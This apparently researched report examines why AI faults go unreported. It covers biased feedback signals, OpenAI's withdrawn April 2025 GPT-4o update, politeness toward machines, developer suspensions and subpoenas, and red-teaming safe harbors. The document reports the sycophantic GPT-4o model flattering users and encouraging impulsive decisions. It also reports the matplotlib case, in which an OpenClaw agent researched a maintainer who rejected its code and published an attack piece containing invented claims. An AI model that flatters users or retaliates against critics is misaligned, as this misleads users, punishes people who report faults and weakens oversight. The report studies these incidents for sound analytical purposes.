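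Implicit feedback, meaning judgements inferred from users' behaviour, solves part of the free-riding problem. Users correct the chatbot for their own benefit, and the developer can learn from the correction without asking for anything more. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to label the tone of the programmers' messages. It labelled about 7% negative and 1% positive, giving more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The labels matched human judgement in 75% of the messages the researchers checked. A developer could use such labels to find conversations worth reading. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and used them to train a model that scores answers.

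Researchers disagree about how useful user feedback is for improving a model. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model replace answers that users had complained about, either from scratch or using the complaint. Training on the replacements that used complaints helped with short test questions, but not with longer, more complex ones. An automatic scorer rated these replacements higher only 19% of the time, or 48% when it was also given the complaint.

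Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring is at fault. They asked models to improve 1,000 real answers, with and without the user's feedback. A large model fixed the user's problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model did so in 53% and 26%. For the cases where the large model fixed the problem only with feedback, they asked an AI judge which of the model's two answers was better. The judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time.

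Another AI model judged whether each problem had been fixed, but on real conversations it agreed only weakly with human checkers. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore also tested answers containing errors they had inserted, where the agreement was much better. In that test, the large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without it, while the small model fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without it. Feedback helped in both tests, so it does seem to contain useful information, though it is less certain how much of that information is retained in training.

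Much implicit feedback also applies to only one person. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then add that it should be vegan. The first recipe was not wrong, and most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan version. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort the negative feedback and kept only the 48% that seemed relevant to everyone who might ask the same question.

Praise can also mislead developers. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users thanked the chatbot for answering harmful requests it should have refused, or praised it to encourage more such answers. A developer that rewarded every answer users liked would train its model to comply with these requests.

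Developers also learn little from implicit feedback about people who give up, because those people send no more messages to analyse. Among the programmers, a more negative tone in the first weeks was only weakly correlated (0.15) with a lower chance of coming back. To infer feedback, a person or a program also has to go through the conversations, so everyone whose chats the developer examines loses some privacy, not just the few users who press a button.

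### How silence distorts the results

Low reporting rates do harm mainly because the people who report are not typical. Suppose a chatbot gives one answer to each of 1,000 users, and 200 of the answers are bad. If 2% of the 800 satisfied users and 6% of the 200 dissatisfied users report, the developer receives 16 positive reports and 12 negative ones. That makes 43% of the reports negative, more than double the true share of bad answers, which is 20%. If only 1% of the dissatisfied users report, the developer receives two negative reports instead of 12, and the negative share falls to 11%, about half the true share.

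Collecting more reports doesn't correct this. With a million answers and the same reporting rates, the shares would still be 43% and 11%. The developer would need to know how much more willing one group is to report than the other, which it can't learn from the reports alone. It could find out by having evaluators grade a random sample of answers, including ones no user rated.

A new version of a model can change who reports, so the bias may not stay constant enough for a developer to compare one version with the next. Suppose an update raises the number of bad answers from 200 to 300, but makes their wording so warm that only 2% of the dissatisfied users complain instead of 6%. The developer now gets 14 positive reports and six negative ones. The negative share falls from 43% to 30%, so the update looks like an improvement.

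Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 13,582 real conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and they warn that data collected this way over-represents unhappy users. Users have more reason to complain in the chat than to say thank you, because only a complaint can get them a better answer. Unhappy users may instead be under-represented when reporting brings no such benefit, as with the Airbnb guests who complained to the company but wrote no review. A developer therefore can't assume that feedback from its button has the same bias it measures in conversations.

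### Failures that users cannot see

In the example, every user recognised a bad answer. Suppose instead that 100 of the 200 bad answers look convincing, and the users who get them report as satisfied users do. If 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users send reports, the developer receives 18 positive reports and six negative ones. About two of the positive reports are for bad answers, and training on them would reward the model for persuasive mistakes.

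Some mistakes are very hard to spot. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted one of their errors in a database command for deleting inactive accounts. They removed the condition that limited it to inactive accounts, so it would delete all of them. The shortened command is valid and looks tidy. A user who knows little about databases might rate it highly, run it and discover the problem only afterwards, perhaps without going back to change the rating. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that ChatGPT users could not revise feedback after sending it.

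Answers were often hard to check in the FeedbackGPT test too. Sharma and colleagues reviewed the conversations and marked about half of the chatbots' turns, with either interface, as presenting information without verifiable support. Those turns were not necessarily false, but users could not easily tell which ones were. Better buttons and stronger promises of privacy would not help people report errors they can't recognize.

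AI judges can't simply replace users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a large model chose correctly between two answers in 72% of cases where it could not correct the error without help, compared with 88% where it could. The model is thus more likely to miss errors when judging if it also misses them when writing.

Other failures go unreported because the people they harm never used the AI system. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot to summarise 200 job applications, and one summary leaves out the applicant's nursing licence. The recruiter could press thumbs-down but has no reason to suspect an error, because the summary looks fine. The applicant would notice the omission but never sees the summary, and receives an ordinary rejection that gives no sign that there is anything to report.

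Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that only people who use ChatGPT can use its feedback features, which excludes everyone else it affects. Unlike an eBay buyer with a broken lamp, who knows that it is broken and who sold it, a job applicant may not know that a recruiter used AI, and would have to find that out before reporting the decision to a public database of AI incidents. If the applicant complains to the employer instead, the employer may correct that one decision without telling the developer.

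### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

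OpenAI first trains a model on example answers, then has it write new ones and scores them with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

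Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by hand were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their concerns.

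OpenAI then put the users' positive ratings ahead of the testers' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

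The testers had overcome most of the obstacles described in this section. They examined the model closely, noticed a problem and told the people in charge. The reports failed because they were vague and OpenAI gave more weight to the ratings. Even a careful report has a low *q* in the inequality if the developer trusts the number of happy users more than the reasons a few unhappy experts give.

People may well have rated honestly, because they liked an answer that agreed with them. But a thumbs-up pressed a few seconds later could not record whether they went on to send an angry email or leave a job. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

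How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its conclusions an early assessment and did not publish the test results or the weight of each reward signal. It also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. User feedback was part of the cause, but it was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem after launch.

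OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good. It also planned to offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers will probably report more than ordinary users, but people who sign up to look for faults may not be those most easily misled by flattering answers.

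## Does the AI system itself give people a reason to hold back criticism?

A user who tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong has little to fear from it. To retaliate as eBay's sellers did, the chatbot would need a way to harm the user, something to gain by doing so and a record of who complained. An ordinary chatbot mostly lacks these, although memory features and internet access can supply them. Even users who expect no retaliation may soften their criticism out of politeness.

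### Means, motive and memory

A chatbot doesn't publish ratings of its users, so a complaint can't follow them elsewhere the way a bad eBay rating could. Within a conversation, though, it could give a critic worse answers or refuse to continue. Anthropic's Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, as Ross (2026) notes in *Should Students Be Polite to AI?*. An Anthropic policy that took effect in November 2026 forbids abuse of its models, but only extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. Users may still get frustrated, push back and test the models. If a developer suspends a critic's account, the company is retaliating, not the model.

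Unlike an eBay seller, a chatbot usually gains nothing from praise, because a conversation doesn't change the underlying model. The developer may later train on users' ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this pushes the model towards flattery rather than retaliation, since an answer that attacked the user would probably earn another thumbs-down. Training might still discourage complaints indirectly. If unrated answers count as neutral, an answer that leaves an unhappy user silent scores better than one that gets a thumbs-down, so a model could drift towards a tone that makes people reluctant to complain, without anyone intending it.

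Many chatbots also start each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a complaint in one doesn't affect answers in the next. This is becoming less common. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes current chatbots as personalised and stateful, meaning that they carry information from one exchange to the next. A chatbot with a record of someone's complaints might answer that person more cautiously, or agree with them more readily. OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy fits the second possibility. If an office shares an assistant, a stored complaint could also appear in an answer to the manager who bought the assistant.

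An AI agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, can harm a critic in more ways than a system without tools. It can publish an article about the critic or write to the critic's colleagues. It may also have something like a motive, because a person who rejects its work can keep it from reaching the goal its operator set.

### Politeness without fear

A dinner guest who dislikes the soup may praise it to the cook out of politeness rather than fear, then tell a friend the truth on the way home. If *d* is the discomfort of being rude, a person now reports when *v* is greater than *c* + *p* × *r* + *d*. The discomfort depends on who is asking, and it can keep people quiet even when the chance of retaliation, *p*, is zero.

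In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people show this courtesy to machines. Thirty students worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance. Ten gave their ratings on the same computer, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper.

*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes how the computer presented 20 facts about American culture and then set a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. It told every student that they had answered eight correctly, and it praised its own teaching so that the polite response was obvious. The students then rated the sessions on 21 items, such as helpfulness and friendliness. The computer called itself "this computer", never "I", and used no language that suggested emotions.

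Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on a different computer. Their ratings also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 2.0 instead of 2.5. Nass and colleagues had predicted both results, reasoning that people who tell the same white lie give more similar answers than people who speak their minds. Ratings on paper were also less favorable and more varied than those on the same computer. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which 30 people used computers that spoke.

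With ten people in each group, a few unusually generous students could have produced much of the difference. Heyselaar repeated the text-based experiment in 2022 with 132 people recruited through a Dutch university, leaving out the paper questionnaire. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, with almost the same spread (2.2 and 2.1). The new experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation), so it could have missed a small one. The participants may also have assumed the two computers were connected through the cloud, and been polite to both.

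Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the technology is new, as a computer that commented on its own performance was in the early 1990s. An older study of handheld computers, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, fits this explanation poorly. Its 25 participants had never owned or used such a device before trying one for seven tasks. They listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of what politeness would produce.

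None of these experiments used a language model. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat chatbots socially because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but this is a prediction, not a result. A modern chatbot says "I", apologises and thanks the user, all of which the original experiment avoided. However, according to research cited in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), politeness towards AI declines over the course of an interaction, and does so faster than between people. Users also take a more direct and authoritative tone with AI. A long-term user may therefore be less reluctant to criticise a chatbot than a first-time user.

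### What people tell AI interviewers

Research on interviews suggests that people are often franker with machines. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites years of evidence that people may be more forthcoming in automated surveys than with a human interviewer, particularly about sensitive topics. *It's only a computer* (2014) argued that a virtual interviewer would make people less afraid to open up and less concerned with making a good impression. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) compared a computer interviewer with one presented as human and found that people did more to appease or defer to the "human" one.

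Making the machine more human-like seems to bring back some of the social pressure. One experiment, summarised in *Understanding Users' Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, compared a plain survey chatbot with one that had human-like features. People spent longer with the second, enjoyed it more and revealed more about themselves. They also showed more social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, though *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* describes the increase as slight. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports another experiment, in which people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as a person, even though most suspected it was a chatbot. But *Talking surveys* found that people disclosed about as many things, on average, to a talking avatar as to a text chatbot. It suggests that the avatar's human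 appearance may have made some people more careful about what they said.

These studies mainly measured what people revealed about themselves. Someone who finds it easy to tell a machine about their drinking may still find it awkward to tell it that it is a poor interviewer. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale on every attribute, including friendliness, clarity and impartiality, although they knew that it was an AI. It may have been a good interviewer, but high ratings alone can't rule out the possibility that respondents were being polite.

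An AI interviewer can also influence the answers. *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment* studied a chatbot that interviewed people about their health behaviour. The chatbot often endorsed the opinions, behaviour or feelings they described, rather than just thanking them. Human interviewers learn to avoid this because people can infer from it which answers are welcome.

If a developer has its own model interview users about that same model, the party asking is also the one being judged. Nass and colleagues found the kindest ratings under this arrangement. The interviews could still produce useful complaints, because the model can ask what went wrong when a user writes only "bad answer". But the average rating would be harder to trust, and as with the thumbs buttons, a warmer version could look better than it is. Suppose users privately think the old version deserves 7.0 out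 of 10 and the new one 6.8. If politeness adds 0.1 to the rating of the curt old version and 0.5 to that of the warm new one, the developer sees the score rise from 7.1 to 7.3 and concludes that the product has improved.

The developer could check for this by copying the experiment and sending a random half of the users to a plain questionnaire with the same questions. The difference between the groups would show how much the interviewer affects the ratings. The comparison wouldn't show how many users in both groups held back because they knew the developer would read their answers.

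### Surveys about fear of AI

In December 2024, the publisher Future asked 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain whether they were polite to AI and whether fear was a reason. According to TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 67% of the American AI users and 71% of the British ones said they were polite to it. Of these polite users, 18% of the Americans and 17% of the British said they were polite in case of a robot uprising, and the others said it was nice or the right thing to do.

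That comes to about 12% of AI users in each country. Only about half of the people surveyed used AI, so the figure represents roughly 60 people. Some of them were probably joking. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, which covers the same survey, calls the fear "tongue-in-cheek". It also reports that the share fell from 18% in the previous poll to 12%, whereas TechRadar gives 18% as the share of polite Americans in the new poll. Because the two sites disagree about what the 18% measures, it can't show whether fear of AI is rising or falling.

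Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* gives a higher number. In its June 2024 poll of 2,000 Americans, 39% thought that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day "be taken into account somehow". The respondents had opted in to online surveys for small rewards, and the question didn't specify who would take the behaviour into account or whether this would harm anyone. Among those who were polite to AI, 68% explained it by saying "it's just my way".

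Being polite is also different from withholding criticism, since a user who writes "Please check this again, because the date is wrong" is still reporting an error. None of these polls asked whether people had kept quiet about a bad answer out of fear of the AI.

Other surveys differ widely on how polite people are to AI. A YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries found that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI, according to KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*. Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, reports a much higher share for Britain. A third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*. Those users, at least, don't seem to have worried much about how the chatbot would respond.

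### The matplotlib case

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its work. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that has about 130 million downloads a month. He described the attack in a series of blog posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The maintainers had been struggling with a surge of poor AI-written code and had adopted a rule that any new code must involve a human who can show that they understand it.

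An account belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a request for a small speed improvement that the maintainers had labelled a good first task. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model a personality and leave it to work on a computer and the internet. Shambaugh closed the proposal and considered doing so routine.

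The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. In about 1,100 words, it accused him of prejudice, claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as facts. In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

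The agent later apologised in the discussion of its code and in another blog post, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept proposing changes to other projects. Shambaugh also reported, in *More Things Have Happened*, that an article about the case in the technology magazine Ars Technica contained quotations he had never written. The magazine admitted that they had come from an AI tool, and the reporter apologised.

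#### The instructions and the operator's account

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the account in *The Operator Came Forward*, along with the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find and fix bugs, blog often about its work, and manage its own reminders for checking replies. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

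The operator said most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking them. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent told them about the angry reactions, they told it only to "act more professional". They didn't explain why they left it running for six days after the attack.

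The instruction file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. It also encouraged the agent to call things out and champion free speech. The file included instructions not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and said everything else was "fair game". No line told the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

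The file also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it as the agent learned about itself. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. If the agent added them, no person chose the most combative parts of its personality.

#### How autonomous was the agent?

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human pretending to be an AI was responsible. In the first case, he thought the operator had probably written part of the combative file and the agent had edited the rest.

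Much of his evidence concerns the agent's activity on GitHub, the website where matplotlib's developers share and discuss code. In *Forensics and More Fallout*, he showed that the agent's GitHub account had been active at regular intervals for 59 hours. The attack appeared eight hours in. The agent also researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could have. Its posts read like typical AI writing, whereas the operator's written account had spelling mistakes and a different style.

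This evidence makes a human impostor unlikely, but we can learn much less from it about who had the idea for the attack. Someone who usually sent messages of five to ten words could have ordered the attack in an equally short one, which wouldn't appear in the GitHub records. Shambaugh acknowledged the operator could contact the agent throughout. In a later interview, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he said someone could have steered the agent part of the time, though clearly not for all 59 hours.

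The operator's account isn't enough to settle who was responsible, because nobody has verified it and an operator who had ordered the attack would have every reason to deny it. The operator could also have made up the instruction file. The agent's blog showed the same text except for the last few lines, but the operator had access to that blog. A commenter on Shambaugh's post doubted that the agent had acted alone, because the attack differed so much in tone from its other writing. The commenter suspected that a person was using the agent as a character in a role-play. Shambaugh had already addressed such possibilities by pointing out that the agent had apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone who wanted to cause trouble.

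The agent's statements don't help much. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but only after the matplotlib incident, which matches the operator's account. But it also said it had deployed itself and given itself this advice. Shambaugh called the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

#### What one case can establish

The case shows that someone who rejects an AI agent's work can suffer a personal attack that the agent researched, wrote and published. Whether the operator asked for the attack makes little difference to the critic, but it affects how such attacks can be prevented. Liability could deter operators from ordering them. If agents produce them from ordinary instructions, operators would also need to restrict what an agent can publish without approval.

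One case can't show how likely retaliation is. Shambaugh wrote that OpenClaw had reached hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but nobody counted how often people rejected an agent's work or how often the agent retaliated. Some targets might never have found the post about them, or chosen not to draw attention to it. The case also involved an agent with a blog and permission to post on it, so it provides no evidence that a chatbot would retaliate against a user who pressed thumbs-down.

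The harm was limited partly because Shambaugh was well prepared. He recognised that an AI agent had written the post, so he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and he had time to publish a detailed reply the same day. He thought a similar attack could work against someone else, and worried that an employer's AI system might find the post and treat it as a fair account of him.

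An eBay seller who retaliated too often risked putting off buyers, but MJ Rathbun had no comparable reputation to lose, because its anonymous operator could have started again with a new name. Shambaugh therefore called for rules that would make agents traceable to the people responsible for them. He himself rejected the code and then criticised the agent in public, so his case shows that retaliation can happen but not that it silences people.

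## How can developers and employers punish users and outside researchers who report faults?

A developer can suspend a critic's account, sue the critic for breaking its terms, refuse later requests for access, or use a lawsuit to demand the critic's private documents. Critics have lost accounts and received demands for documents, but the evidence that developers sue testers or refuse them access in retaliation consists mostly of researchers' fears.

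### Suspended accounts

Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*, lost several accounts after he criticised the image generator Midjourney. In late 2023 he found that short prompts about well-known films produced images almost identical to scenes from them. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day. Gary Marcus, a scientist who often criticises AI companies, reported this in *An artist fights back* and called it retaliation.

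Southen opened new accounts, and he and Marcus continued the work. They found that the single word "screencap" was enough to produce images that closely resembled film frames. They report in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that Midjourney banned the new accounts too and kept the subscription fees. They believe the company was trying to suppress their findings.

Their main evidence is that the bans followed Southen's public reports. But he was also deliberately producing images that seemed to infringe copyright, and Midjourney, which some artists had already sued, had reason to stop that whether or not he published anything. Other users repeated the results within two days. If Midjourney left their accounts open, retaliation would be the more likely explanation, but if it banned them too, the bans would look more like routine enforcement. The eBay researchers could compare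 sellers' reactions across thousands of sales, but this case involves only one user, and Midjourney gave him no reason for the bans.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney suspended researchers most often, while OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check whether the suspended accounts belonged to careful testers. The only case they describe is Southen's, and he is one of the paper's 23 authors, so their account is not independent.

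A suspended researcher can lose much more than the subscription, because several other projects may depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new one. They compared the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and found that only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

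### Terms of service and lawsuits

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models, such as generating hate speech or getting around safeguards. Researchers often have to do these things to find out whether the safeguards work. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, which allow the developer to close the researcher's account or sue.

Midjourney rewrote its terms just before Christmas 2023, soon after Southen's first reports. Under the new terms, users who tried to violate copyright risked legal action or a permanent ban. In another passage, the company warned anyone whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money". Marcus and Southen point out that the new wording could discourage people from testing whether the system copies films. It could equally discourage people who want to sell the copies.

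Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they were given. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies have used the first law against security researchers, according to Longpre and colleagues, though it is less clear how either law applies to someone who only types a clever prompt.

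Their example from generative AI is a dispute between OpenAI and the New York Times. The newspaper had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, citing as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced almost word for word. In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get this evidence. OpenAI was defending itself and had not sued a researcher for reporting a fault, but testers who read about the case learn that a developer may describe unwelcome testing as hacking.

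Fear of a lawsuit can stop research even if nobody sues. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them. Like outside researchers who test AI models, these researchers relied on a company for access to what they were studying.

### Refusing later access

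Some developers give approved researchers free use of their models or a closer look at how the models work. A developer that disliked a researcher's last paper could reject their next application. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI helps them get into its programmes, and they worry that companies favour people who share the companies' values.

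They give no example of a developer turning someone down because of a critical finding. An applicant punished this way would struggle to prove it, because companies often don't answer applications or explain rejections. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having too few staff to handle the backlog may be part of the reason. An applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is annoyed or busy, and may be more careful next time either way.

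Developers can also choose which outside testers to invite. OpenAI selects members of its testing network through an application process and assigns work at its own discretion, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI could drop a critical member without a ban or a letter by giving the work to someone else.

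### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In August 2025, OpenAI served two subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) at Tyler Johnston's home in Oklahoma, one to him and one to his organisation. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It had helped to publish a 50-page report on OpenAI and had gathered more than 10,000 signatures for an open letter about the company's plan to become a for-profit business. At least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

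The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Musk, who runs a competing AI company, was trying to stop OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI suspected that he was funding its critics, but it asked for much more than evidence of that. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the Midas Project to identify all its donors, say when and how much they had given, and hand over every document and message about OpenAI's governance and structure. OpenAI also asked Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, for communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had worked on.

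OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that subpoenas were a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said Encode had supported Musk in the case without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon later said that the other nonprofits had also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have Musk's backing. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the aim was transparency about the groups' funders (The Decoder, *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*).

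This explains why OpenAI asked about money, but not why it needed Encode's messages about a safety law. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk, and that public tax records already showed his organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena months after telling OpenAI that it had no relationship with Musk. But lawyers often start with broad requests and expect to negotiate, and OpenAI had little reason to take its critics' word in a lawsuit of this size. The broad requests are good evidence that OpenAI didn't mind burdening its critics, but weaker evidence that it set out to punish them.

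The court also had doubts about how much OpenAI was asking for. In August 2025, a judge said the court was reconsidering its permission for OpenAI to investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company after seeing how broadly OpenAI was using that permission. A magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into the offer for the time being, Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was not judging whether OpenAI had treated the nonprofits fairly.

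A subpoena can be costly even for someone who hands over nothing. Encode told OpenAI that it would not provide any documents because Musk did not fund it, and two months after the subpoena Encode had heard nothing more. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands. Johnston's lawyers told him that he didn't have to produce everything, but when he later applied for legal insurance, every insurer refused, at least one explicitly because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

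The demands also put at risk people who had never received a subpoena. The Midas Project had based its report on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and its files included private information about people who had signed the letter. If Johnston had complied, OpenAI could have learned who they were. A source therefore has to consider whether a court could force a journalist or nonprofit to reveal what they promised to keep secret.

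Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, waited until SB 53 became law to describe his subpoena at length in public. He said he had not wanted a quarrel with OpenAI to distract from the bill, so his delay is not an example of silence from fear. He and Johnston both criticised OpenAI publicly afterwards. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, also criticised the company, in a post he described as "possibly a risk to my whole career". If the subpoenas silenced anyone, it was probably smaller groups that saw what had happened and decided not to criticise OpenAI, but nobody has counted them.

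The nonprofits were campaigning about OpenAI's structure and about legislation, not reporting faults in its models. A developer has more reason to tolerate someone who finds a bug, because fixing the bug improves its product. The subpoenas are therefore better evidence of the legal pressure a developer can apply than of the risk to an ordinary tester.

### What frightened researchers avoid

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues gave the first full account of the chilling effect on AI testing. They describe researchers who wait for someone else to test a model and then copy that person's methods, assuming the developer will tolerate what it tolerated before. Some choose milder tests than they think the problem deserves, such as getting a model to produce offensive text when offensive pictures would be more revealing. Others find a fault but tell only a few close colleagues, so the developer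 and the public learn about it late or not at all.

Researchers also prefer models they can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, because they can test them on their own computers, where the developer has no account to suspend. This preference can distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models have 100 serious faults each. Researchers test the downloadable one freely and publish 40 faults, but test the other cautiously and publish 15. A buyer who counts the published faults will think the second model is much safer.

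The evidence for these habits comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. They did not survey a random sample of researchers or count abandoned projects. They acknowledge that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, not from those too worried to start. This would make the effect look smaller than it is. But they were also arguing for new protections, and people who have had trouble with a developer are more likely to join such a discussion, which would make the effect look larger. The paper shows that some researchers change their work to avoid punishment, but not what share of research this affects.

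### Why developers want these powers

The terms of service that frighten researchers also let developers stop people who want to cause harm. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will refuse to give bomb-making instructions types the same words as someone who wants to make a bomb. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask for such instructions and 50 belong to researchers. Suspending them all would wrongly punish 50 people, but if the developer spares everyone who claims to be a researcher, the other 950 will soon make the same claim.

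Publication carries a similar risk. Publishing a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can help other researchers confirm the fault, but it also lets anyone else use the prompt until the developer fixes the model. Security researchers usually tell the company first and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, so a developer that demands a few months of secrecy is not necessarily hiding anything.

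Longpre and colleagues accept that malicious users need deterring, but they object that the developer alone decides who counts as malicious, even though it benefits if embarrassing research stops. They also argue that strict enforcement harms honest people most, because a criminal who loses an account can try again under a false name, while a university researcher who wants to publish has to use her own.

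### Legal and technical safe harbors

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or account suspension. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two separate promises.

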